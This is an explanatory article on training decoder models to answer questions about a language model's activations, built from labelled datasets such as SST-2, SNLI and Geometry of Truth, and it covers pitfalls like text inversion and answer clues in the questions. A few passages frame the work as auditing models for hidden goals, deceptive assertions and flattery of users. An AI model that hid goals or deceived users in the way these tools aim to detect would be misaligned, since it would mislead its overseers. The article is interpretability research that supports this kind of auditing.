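# Turning labelled text datasets into questions about a language model's activations

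## What it means to ask a question about an activation

Activation question answering is a family of methods in interpretability, the study of what neural networks represent and compute. Researchers run a language model on some text, copy the numbers it computes along the way, called activations, and feed them to a second language model, which they have trained to answer questions about them in ordinary English. The questions can be about the text ("Is this a complaint?") or the model that processed it ("What tone will the assistant take?"). The main attraction is that an auditor who suspects a model has a hidden goal can type a question instead of building a new tool.

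The second model needs training examples that each contain activations, a question and a correct answer, and no ready-made collection of these exists. One easy source is text that people labelled for other purposes, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, or statements marked true or false. A short script can turn each label into a question with a known answer. What a model learns from these examples is much less clear. It may learn to read another model's internal state, or it may learn to classify text that it receives as activations instead of words.

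### The target model and its activations

The model under study is the target model. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe a layer's work as addition, which in simplified notation is

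h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

Here h_(ℓ−1) is the vector entering layer ℓ, and h_ℓ is the vector leaving it. a_ℓ is the output of the attention component, which moves information between token positions, and m_ℓ is the output of the MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. The running total is called the residual stream. An activation here means the value of that total at one layer for one token.

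In these models, attention at each position covers only that position and earlier ones. The activation at the first word of a review can therefore reflect only that word, but later activations can carry information about the text before them, so a single vector from near the end can be enough to ask about the whole text.

### How a vector enters the decoder

The decoder is the model that answers the questions; some researchers call it a verbaliser or an oracle. It usually starts as a copy of the target model. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained their decoders mostly by adding a LoRA adapter to such a copy. The adapter is a set of small matrices that add a correction to the model's existing weights, which stay fixed. With the adapter off, the decoder is identical to the target model, so the same weights can produce the activations and then, with the adapter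 on, answer questions about them. Training a decoder for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, took about ten hours on one H100 GPU.

A language model normally takes in text, so the vector needs somewhere to go. Karvonen and colleagues write a prompt that contains the number of the layer the vector came from, one placeholder token per vector (an ordinary question mark) and then the question. The decoder processes this prompt in the usual way through its first two layers. At that point the code alters the residual stream at each placeholder position i:

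h′_i = h_i + ‖h_i‖ · v_i / ‖v_i‖

Here h_i is the decoder's activation at the placeholder, and v_i is the vector from the target model. The double bars denote a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing v_i by its length gives a vector of length one in the same direction, and multiplying by ‖h_i‖ scales that vector to the length of h_i. The sum h′_i then passes through the remaining layers, where attention can carry information from the placeholder position to the words of the question and, later, the answer.

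For example, suppose h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 20). Rescaling v to length 5 gives (0, 5), and adding that to h gives h′ = (3, 9). Starting from v = (0, 0.2) would give the same h′, so the decoder receives the direction of the target's activation but not its magnitude. Rescaling also puts vectors from different sources on the same scale, so the same decoder can take activations from several layers, or the difference between two models' activations, without separate calibration.

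The formula is one of several workable designs. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024), an earlier system, overwrote the placeholder's activation after the first layer. When Karvonen and colleagues tried overwriting, the activations at the placeholder positions grew during training to about 20 times their former length when they injected after the first layer, and to about 100,000 times when they injected after the second. Adding a vector of matched length fixed this. The choice of layer mattered less. On Llama-3.3-70B, injecting after the first layer lowered scores by 1 to 11 percent across three evaluations, while two smaller models showed no significant difference in training loss. For Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed model, Karvonen and colleagues kept the overwriting and trained all the weights instead of an adapter.

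Patchscopes, a method from 2024, skips the training. It inserts an activation into a prompt for an unmodified model and lets the model continue the text. Barez and colleagues point out that the inserted activation can push the model outside the range of activations it normally handles, which distorts or loses information. Karvonen and colleagues found that untrained copies scored near chance on yes/no questions about labelled text, but they suspect that sensitivity to the prompt's format explains much of that failure.

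### One labelled review, from start to finish

SST-2 is a collection of fragments from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. For example, the fragment "contains no wit, only labored gags" is labelled negative. A script turns this example into a question by inserting the label into the template "Is this a [label] review?", which produces "Is this a negative review?" with the answer "Yes". If the script inserts the wrong label instead, the question becomes "Is this a positive review?" and the answer is "No".

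The target model processes the fragment without being asked for an opinion of the film, and the code ignores any text the model might generate. The code copies the activation at a token near the end, for example from layer 18, and builds the decoder's prompt: "Layer 18: ? Is this a negative review?" This prompt doesn't include the fragment's six words, so apart from the question itself, the decoder can use only the information in the vector added at the question mark after "18:".

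Training then works as it does for any language model that learns from worked answers. For a one-word answer the quantity to minimise is

L = −log p_φ("Yes" | q, v)

where q is the prompt with its question, v the injected vector, and p_φ the probability that the decoder, with adapter weights φ, assigns to the correct answer. A decoder that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69; at 0.9 the loss falls to 0.11. Each step nudges φ to make the correct answer more probable and leaves the target model as it was. Karvonen and colleagues repeated this over 336,000 converted examples from seven sets of classification data.

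### The other training tasks

Converted examples made up about a third of their training data. Another 64,000 items came from Pan and colleagues, who had defined the general task, LatentQA, as answering open-ended questions about activations. These items, which Karvonen and colleagues named system-prompt questions (SPQA), start with an instruction to the target model. In an example that Barez and colleagues reproduce, the instruction is to evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris in the next reply. The question is how the assistant crafts its responses, and the answer mentions a sense of self-assured victory. A commercial language model wrote the instruction, question and answer.

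For some of these items, the vectors come only from the user's message, or from the message and the assistant's reply. The decoder then gets no activations from the instruction's own tokens and has to rely on whatever information about the instruction attention carried into later tokens. Asking about the instruction in these cases is closer to asking about the model's state than "Is this a negative review?" is. But the answers still come from the written instruction, not from inspecting the vector, and the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *LatentQA* accordingly calls the dataset "pseudo-labeled".

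The remaining 600,000 items are context prediction tasks, which need no labels. The decoder receives the activations of one or more consecutive tokens and has to produce the tokens that came just before or just after them. Half the text comes from web pages and half from logged conversations with chatbots. Karvonen and colleagues give the maximum length of the passage to be predicted as 20 tokens in the body of their paper and 50 in its appendix. The passage never overlaps with the tokens whose activations the decoder receives, which is meant to stop the decoder from merely repeating those tokens. But predicting the *preceding* tokens still trains the decoder to recover text from activations, and it could use that skill to answer any other question.

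The idea of turning labels into questions comes from earlier work on text alone. McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *The Natural Language Decathlon*, cast ten language tasks, including sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), as question answering over a passage, so that one network could learn all ten without task-specific parts. Other researchers used inference as the common format, turning each candidate label into a sentence and having the model decide whether the text implies it. *Adapting Language Models for Zero-shot Learning by Meta-tuning* (2021) describes a collection of 43 existing datasets with 441 label descriptions written as questions like "Does the user like this movie?". Models fine-tuned on that collection did better on unseen tasks than both a question-answering model of the same size and the best earlier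 system based on inference. Pan and colleagues replaced the text with activations but used newly written questions, and Karvonen and colleagues returned to using the older labelled datasets.

### How this differs from a probe and from a text classifier

The older way to test an activation for a property is a linear probe, a simple classifier of the form

ŷ = g(W h + b)

where h is the activation, W and b are learned weights, and g turns the result into a prediction. For SST-2 a single row of weights suffices, one for each number in the activation. The probe multiplies, adds up and reports how likely the review is to be negative. It can answer no other question; to ask whether a sentence is in the past tense, a researcher has to collect labels for tense and train another probe. With a decoder the question is part of the input. Anthropic, where several of the paper's authors work, describes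 the hope as probes "on demand": the researcher writes down the property in words and needs no new training run.

This flexibility has a drawback besides the extra computing. A linear probe is so weak that it can hardly work out a property itself, so its success is fair evidence that the information was already present in the activation in a simple form (though not, as Barez and colleagues stress, that the target model uses it). A decoder is a full language model and could work out the property itself. Anthropic gives the example of a target model that has represented various facts about a user without combining them to conclude that the user is Irish. A decoder trained to predict demographics might combine them itself and answer "Irish", which would describe an inference the target model never made.

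An ordinary text classifier, by contrast, takes the words "contains no wit, only labored gags" and outputs "negative". Researchers could train it on the same SST-2 labels, and even on the same questions, but nobody would take its accuracy as evidence about another model's internals. For a single converted example, the decoder's task differs from the classifier's only in that the decoder receives an activation instead of the text.

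### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose the decoder answers "Yes" to the SST-2 question. The target model may have formed something like a judgement that the review is hostile, and the decoder may have picked up that judgement from the vector. Or the vector may have carried enough of the wording ("no wit", "gags") for the decoder to recover the gist of the fragment and judge it itself, as any competent language model could. This second route is called text inversion, which means recovering the input from the activations and answering from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) raised it as a general concern about such decoders. Karvonen and colleagues gave the decoder a single vector in two-thirds of their converted examples because many classification tasks become solvable by inversion once the decoder has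 activations from the whole text.

Accuracy on SST-2 cannot distinguish the two routes, because the label describes the fragment and both routes lead to it. The routes give different answers only if the target model misreads the review. If the target took "contains no wit, only labored gags" for praise, a decoder that faithfully reported the target's state would answer "No". The answer key would mark this wrong, and the next training step would push the decoder towards the answer that the text supports.

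## Choosing which labelled datasets to convert

Training teaches the decoder to answer with the dataset's labels, so the choice of dataset determines what the decoder learns to report and how often those labels are wrong.

### What the labels describe

Some labels describe the wording of a text, such as its language, the tense of its verb, whether its subject is singular or plural, or whether it mentions London. Others describe its meaning, such as whether a review is hostile, what a news story is about, or whether one sentence contradicts another. A reader has to understand the text to assign these labels but needs little other information.

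Other labels record facts about the world. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) labels "The city of Baghdad is in China" as false, which a reader can't tell from the sentence alone. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) assembles 113 two-class datasets for testing probes. In one, the text is only an athlete's name, such as "Jimmy Butler", and the label records whether the athlete plays basketball. In another, the text is a headline and the label records whether it ran on the front page, which a reader could only guess.

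World labels at least require knowledge that the text doesn't contain. But a decoder that starts as a copy of the target model has that knowledge too, so a correct answer doesn't show which model the knowledge came from.

None of these labels describes the target model. For example, a sentence saying that Baghdad is in China is labelled false whichever model reads it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the system-prompt questions, which are about the specifics of a prompt, not the model's internal reasoning.

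### Fourteen converted datasets

Karvonen and colleagues trained their decoders, which they call Activation Oracles, on seven labelled datasets and kept seven others for testing. The table gives one of their examples for each dataset, except that Geometry of Truth and Relations (a set of factual relations) share a row.

| Use | Dataset and source | Label describes | Question | Text given to the target model | Answer |
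|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Geometry of Truth; Relations | World | Is this statement true? | The city of Paris is in Italy. | No |
| Training | SST-2, film reviews | Meaning | Is this a negative review? | contains no wit, only labored gags | Yes |
| Training | MD Gender, a gender-bias corpus | World | Am I reading about a male person here? | Max Landis is a comic book writer … This text is about Max Landis. | Yes |
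| Training | SNLI, sentence pairs | Meaning | Is the next sentence logically consistent with what came before? The man is sleeping. | A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country. | No |
| Training | NER, a named-entity corpus | Wording | Does this text mention London? | Thousands of protesters have marched through London | Yes |
| Training | Tense, from a Kaggle dataset and a part-of-speech dataset | Wording | Is this statement in the present tense? | They played soccer yesterday | No |
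| Held out | AG News | Meaning | Is this article about Sports? | Ky. Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides … | No |
| Held out | Language identification, from WiLI-2018 | Wording | Is this text written in English? | de spons behoort tot het geslacht haliclona … | No |
| Held out | Singular/plural, generated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Wording | Is this sentence referring to one individual? | Sarah and Mike are dancing. | No |
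| Held out | Trump headlines, from the 113-set collection | Meaning | Is this headline about Donald Trump? | House G.O.P. Signals Break With Trump Over Tariff Threat. | Yes |
| Held out | Obama headlines, same collection | Meaning | Is this headline about Barack Obama? | Obama Sticks to a Deadline in Iraq. | Yes |
| Held out | China headlines, same collection | Meaning | Is this headline about China? | China Asks U.S. to End Close-Up Military Surveillance. | Yes |
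| Held out | Historical figure is male, same collection | World | Is this person a male? | Margaret of Clisson | No |

The sorting is rough because all three headline examples contain the name in the question, so a decoder could answer a question about meaning from the wording alone.

### Sentiment and entailment

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the 2013 corpus behind SST-2, contains phrases from film reviews that crowd workers rated from very negative to very positive. SST-2 leaves out the neutral phrases and splits the rest into positive and negative. The raters saw each phrase on its own, so the label describes the tone of the phrase, which may differ from the reviewer's verdict on the film.

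If a review fragment ends in "awful", an activation taken at that word is enough to reveal the sentiment. "Contains no wit, only labored gags" is harder because "wit" and "gags" could both appear in a favourable review of a comedy, so the vector must also carry the effect of "no" and "labored". A correct answer shows only that some of the fragment's negative tone reached the vector.

Error rates for labels like these depend a good deal on who checks them. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. The majority disagreed with 25 percent of the labels, whereas human speakers in CoLA's original validation had disagreed with 13 percent. But the sentences listed as mislabelled include "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is literary but grammatical, so the 25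 percent probably includes some errors by the models. Either error rate would matter in training, because a wrong label can penalize the decoder for a correct answer.

SNLI has a different problem, which is that each label describes a pair of sentences and the target model reads only the first. The first sentence is an existing photo caption. Crowd workers wrote the second to go with it, and the label records whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the converted version, the second sentence is part of the decoder's question. When the target processes "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country", its input doesn't include the claim that the man is sleeping, so its activations can't contain a judgement about that claim. The decoder has to get the gist of the caption from the vector and do the inference itself. This may be good practice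 at extracting content, but even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the target model recognises contradictions. To test that, both sentences would have to be in the text that the target reads.

### Named entities

The NER examples come from a large corpus that software annotated and people then partly corrected. The question is whether a text mentions a given name, so errors in the entity's category matter less than missed names or names cut at the wrong point.

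Copying is the larger concern. In "Thousands of protesters have marched through London" the answer is the last word, and Karvonen and colleagues take their single vectors from within five tokens of the end. An activation at "London" carries information about that word. Marks and Tegmark plotted activations from the last word of their statements instead of the full stop after it. In some plots the activations grouped mainly by that word, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

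One dataset in the 113-set collection labels English texts by whether they contain the phrase "living room". Kantamneni and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation down into a small number of active features, and found one feature that picked out these texts with an AUC of 0.999. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" item scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" item, so 0.5 is guessing.) When they translated the texts into French, the same feature's AUC fell to 0.64, so it had tracked the English words much more than their meaning. Similarly, a correct answer about whether a text mentions a name shows only that a trace of the word survives in the vector. Such questions are useful for teaching a decoder to find specific content, especially when the name occurs well before the sampled token, but the skill they teach is close to recovering the text.

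### News topics

AG News uses the categories that came with its articles, so a story about a football club's share price may count as business or sport depending on where it ran. Many words in a text usually indicate its topic, so a single late vector can carry the topic without any one token giving the answer. A correct answer shows that the vector holds the topic in some form.

The versions in the probing collection need care. A single sparse-autoencoder feature separated each of three AG News classes from the other texts with an AUC of about 0.99, and Kantamneni and colleagues list these datasets as separable by length. Natural length differences between news categories can't explain this, because length could rank one class highest and another lowest but couldn't also separate a third from the rest. The "yes" and "no" texts probably differed in length because of how someone assembled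 or processed them. Karvonen and colleagues list AG News itself as their source, so their data may not have this flaw.

Kantamneni and colleagues describe the Obama dataset as targeting headlines *published during the Obama administration*, but the converted question is whether the headline is *about Barack Obama*. A 2012 headline about a snowstorm would fit their description, yet the correct answer to the question would be "no". The best single feature for this dataset responded to strings of numbers, which suggests that the classes differ in a way unrelated to Obama. Reading a few dozen items from each class before writing the template would catch a mismatch like this.

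Another project chose a wider range of text and relied less on the labels. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), on a decoder that can read several target models, describes a mixture of 17 sources that includes AG News, SST-2, tweets, Wikipedia entries and scientific abstracts. A language model wrote the questions and saw the label only as a hint about what to ask. Its instructions ruled out answers that copied the label or a close synonym. The MD Gender and NER texts had no questions and were used only for training in text reconstruction. This project trains on AG News, while Karvonen and colleagues hold it out for testing, so their scores on it aren't directly comparable.

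### Factual statements

Factual statements seem the most valuable material for an auditor. Marks and Tegmark aim for a technique that determines whether a given model believes a given statement to be true. They made their datasets easy so that failures would reflect the method rather than gaps in the model's knowledge.

Most of the statements come from templates. The template "The city of [city] is in [country]" uses cities of more than 500,000 people from a public database, excluding city-states, cities that share a name with another listed city, and cities outside a list of widely recognised countries. Each remaining city has one true statement and one false one. The false country is drawn at random, in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. Otherwise, since many large cities are in China, a statement ending in "China" would usually be true, and a decoder could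 judge statements by their last word.

For Spanish vocabulary ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", which is false), half the words got a random wrong translation. Marks, who speaks Spanish, then deleted ambiguous words by hand. The comparisons ("x is larger than y") use the numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine without the multiples of ten. That leaves 45 numbers and 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs, each of which also appears with "smaller". Further datasets insert "not" into the city and vocabulary statements or join two city statements with "and" or "or". In the "and" statements each half is true with probability 1/√2, about 0.71, independently of the other, so the whole is true with probability

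(1/√2)² = 1/2

This balances the classes without making the truth of one half a clue to the other.

Marks and Tegmark also adapted three existing datasets that are messier. In one of them, CommonClaim, GPT-3 wrote the statements and people labelled them true, false or neither. Marks and Tegmark kept only the statements on which the labellers agreed, then removed surplus true ones. Some ambiguity remained. For example, "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" is labelled true, which is correct in botany, although cooks treat tomatoes as vegetables.

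A "true" label can differ from what the model represents in several ways, and the easiest to measure is likelihood. Models tend to assign higher probability to true statements about cities than to false ones. For LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between truth and the log probability of the statement was 0.85 for the city statements and 0.95 for the Spanish ones. Inserting "not" reversed the correlations, to −0.63 and −0.89, because the model still assigns high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". A decoder trained only on the affirmative statements could therefore learn to report likelihood instead of truth and score nearly as well. Adding the negated statements to the training data removes most of this problem.

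As a further control, Marks and Tegmark made a dataset of non-factual text ending in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token. Probes trained on it did worse than chance on datasets where truth and likelihood diverge, so the truth probes can't have found only likelihood. But because every statement in the true/false datasets is simple and uncontroversial, they can't separate "true" from "widely believed". They also leave out deception and obedience to an instruction to answer falsely. The model only reads the statements and never asserts one that it represents as false, which is the case an auditor would most like to detect.

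The model can also be wrong about a fact, just as it can misread a review. CommonClaim correctly labels the claim that platypuses are not venomous as false, since the males have venomous spurs. A model that had learned that platypuses are not venomous might represent the claim as true, and only relabelling the item with the model's own answer would make the label match. On the easy statements, the truth and the model's view of it nearly always agree, so the label can't show which of them the decoder has learned to report.

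Changing the model's activations gives better evidence that it represents truth. Marks and Tegmark took the average difference between activations for true and false statements about cities, including negated statements. They added that difference to the activations of false statements about Spanish words and checked whether the model now called them true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, adding the difference scored 0.85, and subtracting it from the activations of true statements scored 0.97. This suggests that the model uses something like truth to produce its output, which accuracy on labels could not establish. However, a control weakens this evidence. A direction from the likelihood dataset scored 0.70 and 0.54 despite being a poor guide to truth, perhaps because likelihood and truth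 coincide so closely in the Spanish statements.

When converting a dataset, the position of the activation matters as much as the label. In LLaMA-2-7B and 13B, information about a whole statement collected at the full stop, but in the 70B model this happened for statements about cities and not for those about Spanish words. "The city of Paris is in Italy." is only about eight tokens long. If activations are sampled from the sentence rather than from the formatting after it, some will come from tokens before "Italy". Those activations can't reflect the country, so the decoder can only guess. *Building Better Activation Oracles* warns, in discussing system-prompt questions, that training on questions the activations can't answer may directly encourage guessing.

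### Gender labels

MD Gender and the historical-figure set both become questions about whether a person is male. There are only two labels, so answering "No" to "male" amounts to answering "female". Non-binary people and texts that give no indication of gender have no correct label. A decoder trained on these questions gets no practice in answering that the gender is unclear, which would be a weakness when it is asked what a model has inferred about its user.

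The historical labels also require less knowledge of history than they seem to. Someone who has never heard of Margaret of Clisson can tell from her first name that she was a woman. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the best single feature for this dataset responded to references to women, particularly pronouns and names, and reached an AUC of 0.892. A correct answer may therefore show only that the vector encodes a first name.

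### Checks before converting a dataset

The target model should be able to do the task when prompted. If it can't tell whether a statement is true, its activations are unlikely to contain the answer, and the decoder will learn to supply its own answer. A model may fail with one question format and succeed with another, so it makes sense to try both open and yes/no questions before rejecting a dataset. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, and the models answered open questions with over 80 percent accuracy but yes/no questions about the same facts with only about 55 percent.

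A linear probe should then be able to predict the label from the activations at the layer and token that the decoder will receive. On Gemma-2-9B, probes on the last token reached an AUC of 0.987 for the Trump headlines but only 0.750 for whether a historical figure was a politician and 0.695 for a set of true/false commonsense questions. If the probe does poorly, a decoder may still succeed, but it is harder to rule out that the decoder worked out the answer itself. The layer also needs checking. Karvonen and colleagues got similar classification scores from layers between 25 and 75 percent of the way through the target model but much worse scores from the first tenth, partly because their decoders had not been trained on layers that early.

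Neither class should dominate, or the decoder can do well by always giving the same answer. Even balanced classes may differ in something trivial. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues found that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A decoder that reads a vector from the end of the text could rely on that difference. A classifier that sees only the length and last token of each text is an easy way to find such problems, but clues in the question need a separate test.

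Memorisation is the hardest of these to exclude. SST-2, SNLI and AG News have been public for years, so a target model's training data may include their texts and labels. Its activations could then encode a memorised label, which would not happen with new text. Prompting the model with the first half of an item and checking whether it reproduces the rest word for word will expose some cases but not all. A few hundred newly written items make a useful comparison. They are easy to produce from templates like those of Marks and Tegmark, which a script can fill with new cities or numbers.

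## Building the examples: questions, wrong answers and activations

Once a dataset passes those checks, a short script can convert it. Karvonen and colleagues made 48,000 examples from each of their seven training datasets, or 336,000 in total. Most of the script is routine, but the choice of wrong answers needs care, because a poor choice lets the decoder score well without using the activations.

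### The procedure

For most datasets, the script goes through these steps for each example:

1. Draw a text and its label, such as a news sentence and the place name "London".
2. Flip a coin. On heads, keep the label. On tails, replace it with a wrong one, chosen at random if there are several.
3. Pick one of about 20 paraphrases of the question template and insert the label, which gives, for example, "Does this text mention London?"
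4. Set the answer to "Yes" for a kept label and "No" for a swapped one.
5. Run the target model on the text, without the question, and copy its activations at the chosen layer and tokens.

These datasets record only correct labels, so every answer would be "Yes" without the coin flip, which makes roughly half the answers in each dataset "No". Geometry of Truth and SNLI already contain both true and false items, so the script skips the swap for these two, asks a paraphrase of "Is this statement true?" and takes the answer from the dataset.

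Swapping a label changes only the question. The target model processes the same sentence whether the question names London or Oslo, so the activations are the same, and the decoder has to compare them with the question. With a true/false statement, the text changes and the question stays the same. On the London item, the decoder can cheat by learning which names usually go with "Yes", but on a true/false statement it would have to exploit some quirk of the text, such as which country the sentence ends in. SNLI needs no swap, but it allows the same kind of cheating as the London item because the question contains one sentence of each pair.

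Karvonen and colleagues compute the activations during training instead of in advance, which avoids storing vectors for every token.

### Which activations to use

Two-thirds of the converted examples, about 224,000, contain a single vector, which the script takes from a random position one to five tokens before the end of the text. The remaining 112,000 contain a run of neighbouring vectors. The run has a random length from 1 to 50 and also ends one to five tokens before the end of the text. Each example uses a layer 25, 50 or 75 percent of the way through the target model, with a third of the examples at each depth.

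Karvonen and colleagues vary the token position because they found that always using the same one, such as the last token before the end-of-text marker, led to "brittle generalization". They give no figures for this. A plausible explanation is that the last token of a sentence is usually a full stop, so a decoder trained only on that position may learn to rely on features specific to full stops. Karvonen and colleagues also favour single vectors, to make text inversion harder.

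That second precaution works less well for short texts. If the script shortens any run that is longer than the text, at least 43 of the 50 possible lengths reach back to the first word of an eight-token statement. The decoder would have a vector for every token up to the end of the run in at least 86 percent of the multi-vector examples built from such statements, or about 29 percent of all examples built from them. A cap relative to the length of the text, say a quarter of its tokens, would limit such runs more strictly than a fixed 50.

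Karvonen and colleagues' decoder for Claude Haiku 3.5 used different settings. Its single vectors always came from the final token, its runs had only two to five vectors, and every vector came from one middle layer. Its accuracy on held-out classification was somewhat low, which they attribute to a learning rate that wasn't the best one for classification. The decoder also differed in several other ways, so this result is only weak evidence that always taking single vectors from the final token lowers accuracy.

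Later work found that the number of positions matters more than their exact pattern. *Building Better Activation Oracles* replaced the mix of single vectors and unbroken runs with a random subset of positions and found no significant change in scores. Supplying more vectors reduced the number of invented details in the answers roughly in proportion, but it also makes the text easier to recover, which is a drawback for anyone converting labelled text. Training on a mixture of single vectors and runs seems a reasonable compromise if researchers report results for the two separately.

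The same project also compared layers in Qwen3-8B. Its starting recipe scored 0.244 on a suite of tests, adjusted for chance. Training on layer 22, about 62 percent of the way through the model, raised the score by 0.025 compared with layer 18, the halfway point. Using layers 21 to 25 together raised it by about 0.05. Most of those tests concern a model's reasoning, so the gain may not carry over to converted datasets, where accuracy varied little between the three trained layers. Other researchers reused the original training data and the three depths in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026).

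### How much the question reveals

If a dataset has equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers, a decoder that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent. A decoder that uses only the question may still do much better, because the answers can be balanced across the whole dataset but unbalanced for individual labels.

Let p(ℓ) be the share of texts whose true label is ℓ, and let q(ℓ) be the share of swapped items that receive ℓ as their wrong label. The script swaps half of the items, so the label appears in "Yes" questions with frequency p(ℓ)/2 and in "No" questions with frequency q(ℓ)/2. Among all questions that name it, the share with the answer "Yes" is therefore

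P(yes | ℓ) = p(ℓ) / (p(ℓ) + q(ℓ))

The question reveals nothing only if p and q are equal for every label.

In AG News, the four topics are equally common, and the script draws wrong topics uniformly. "Sports" is the true label for 1/4 of the texts. It is used as a wrong label when the text is on one of the other three topics (probability 3/4) and the script picks "Sports" from the three wrong topics (probability 1/3). So q = 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, and P(yes | "Sports") = 50 percent, which means that a decoder without useful activations can only guess.

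Names are different because some are much more common than others. Suppose that London is the true entity in 10 percent of the texts and that the script draws wrong names uniformly from a list of 1,000. Then q = 0.9 × 1/1,000 = 0.0009, and

P(yes | "London") = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.0009) ≈ 99 percent

The decoder can answer "Yes" whenever it sees "London" in the question and almost always be right. For rare names, it can usually be right by answering "No". A name that is the true entity in one text out of 10,000 appears as a wrong answer about ten times as often as a right one, so "No" is correct about 91 percent of the time.

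This could inflate the total score. Suppose ten common names account for half the texts, 5 percent each, and 990 rare names share the other half. A decoder that says "Yes" to the ten and "No" to the rest gets half the "Yes" items and about 99 percent of the "No" items right, for an accuracy of about 75 percent. Someone who expected 50 percent from guessing would mistake this for modest success at reading activations.

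Drawing wrong names in proportion to how often they occur as true names removes most of the problem. The next table assumes that every name other than London is rare.

| Label in the question | How the script draws wrong labels | True label for (p) | Wrong label for (q) | Share of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | Uniformly from the other topics | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| London | Uniformly from 1,000 names | 10% | 0.09% | 99% |
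| A rare name | Uniformly from 1,000 names | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9% |
| London | By frequency | 10% | 9% | 53% |
| A rare name | By frequency | 0.01% | 0.0101% | 50% |

London stays slightly above 50 percent because it can't be a wrong answer for texts labelled London. Shuffling removes this remaining excess. The script copies the list of true labels, rearranges the copy until no text is paired with its own label, and takes the wrong answers from the rearranged list. Each label is then a wrong answer as often as a right one, apart from chance variation in the coin flips. This works as long as no label covers more than half of the texts. Karvonen and colleagues used the same method for a different purpose when they gave invented people each other's favourite foods and sports.

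In a dataset with only two labels, each example has only one possible wrong answer. If 60 percent of the film fragments were positive, the answer to "Is this a positive review?" would be "Yes" 60 percent of the time. Changing how often the script swaps labels can't balance both questions, so the script has to drop positive fragments until the classes are equal. The gender data also needs a check for balance, since a collection of biographies could easily contain far more men than women.

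Karvonen and colleagues describe how they pick wrong labels only as "we choose a random one", which could mean a uniform draw or a draw weighted by frequency. The difference is slight for topics, but for names it could decide whether training gives the decoder any incentive to use the activations. Anyone who reuses their data can check which method they used by counting the answers for each name.

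### The question-only baseline

Counting works when the question has a single slot for a label. For freer wording, the general test is a question-only baseline, which is the score a model reaches when given the question but no informative activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* points out that activation decoders need this baseline because the decoder is itself a capable language model and can sometimes answer without using the activations.

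One version trains a separate model on the questions and answers alone. This model should start from the same base model as the decoder and get the same number of examples, since a weaker model would miss some of the clues. The vector can be a single random vector used in every example. An all-zero vector won't work with the injection formula of Karvonen and colleagues, which divides by the vector's length.

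Another version tests the finished decoder. The researcher keeps each question and its answer but takes the activations from a different text, chosen at random. A decoder that relies on the activations now answers about the wrong text, so its score falls to around 50 percent, while one that has learned to say "Yes" to "London" keeps its score. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes a similar "swap test" for single answers, which checks whether the answer changes when the activations come from a meaningfully different context. The paper used this test as one item in a scoring rubric for reinforcement learning, and training on that rubric improved some results and worsened others. The test could work equally well as a diagnostic, without being used in training.

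The two versions can give different results. If a separate model scores 75 percent from the questions alone, and the decoder falls to 50 percent when its activations come from another text, then the questions contain clues but the decoder has not relied on them.

Karvonen and colleagues report no question-only baseline. Their comparison with untrained copies can't replace one, because an untrained copy hasn't had the chance to learn that "London" in a question usually means the answer is "Yes". A clue that works only in the training data wouldn't raise scores on a different dataset. But it would still make training less useful, because an example gives the decoder little practice at using activations when it can get the answer from the question.

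A decoder can also give unbalanced answers after training on balanced data. The decoders for Qwen often default to "No" on new tasks. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that the original decoder had an accuracy of 50 percent but an AUC of 0.83 in a test of whether a model was flattering its user. The decoder generally gave higher yes-scores to items whose correct answer was "Yes", but not high enough to change its answer. A question-only baseline should therefore report AUC as well as accuracy, because accuracy alone could miss a clue in the question if the model generally prefers "No".

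### The hypothesis problem in SNLI

Crowd workers wrote the wrong answers in SNLI, so a better rule for sampling them won't help. For each photo caption, they wrote three sentences, called hypotheses: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. The converted question contains the whole hypothesis, such as "The man is sleeping", so the caption is the only information the decoder needs from the activations.

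Researchers have known since 2018 that the label can often be predicted without the caption. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis. It chose the right one of three labels 67.0 percent of the time, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) got 69.0 percent with a neural network in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Stronger models pick up more clues. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a fine-tuned BERT reached 72 percent on a filtered version of SNLI, compared with 64 percent for a basic word-count classifier. A decoder built on a modern language model is likely to pick up at least as many clues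 as BERT.

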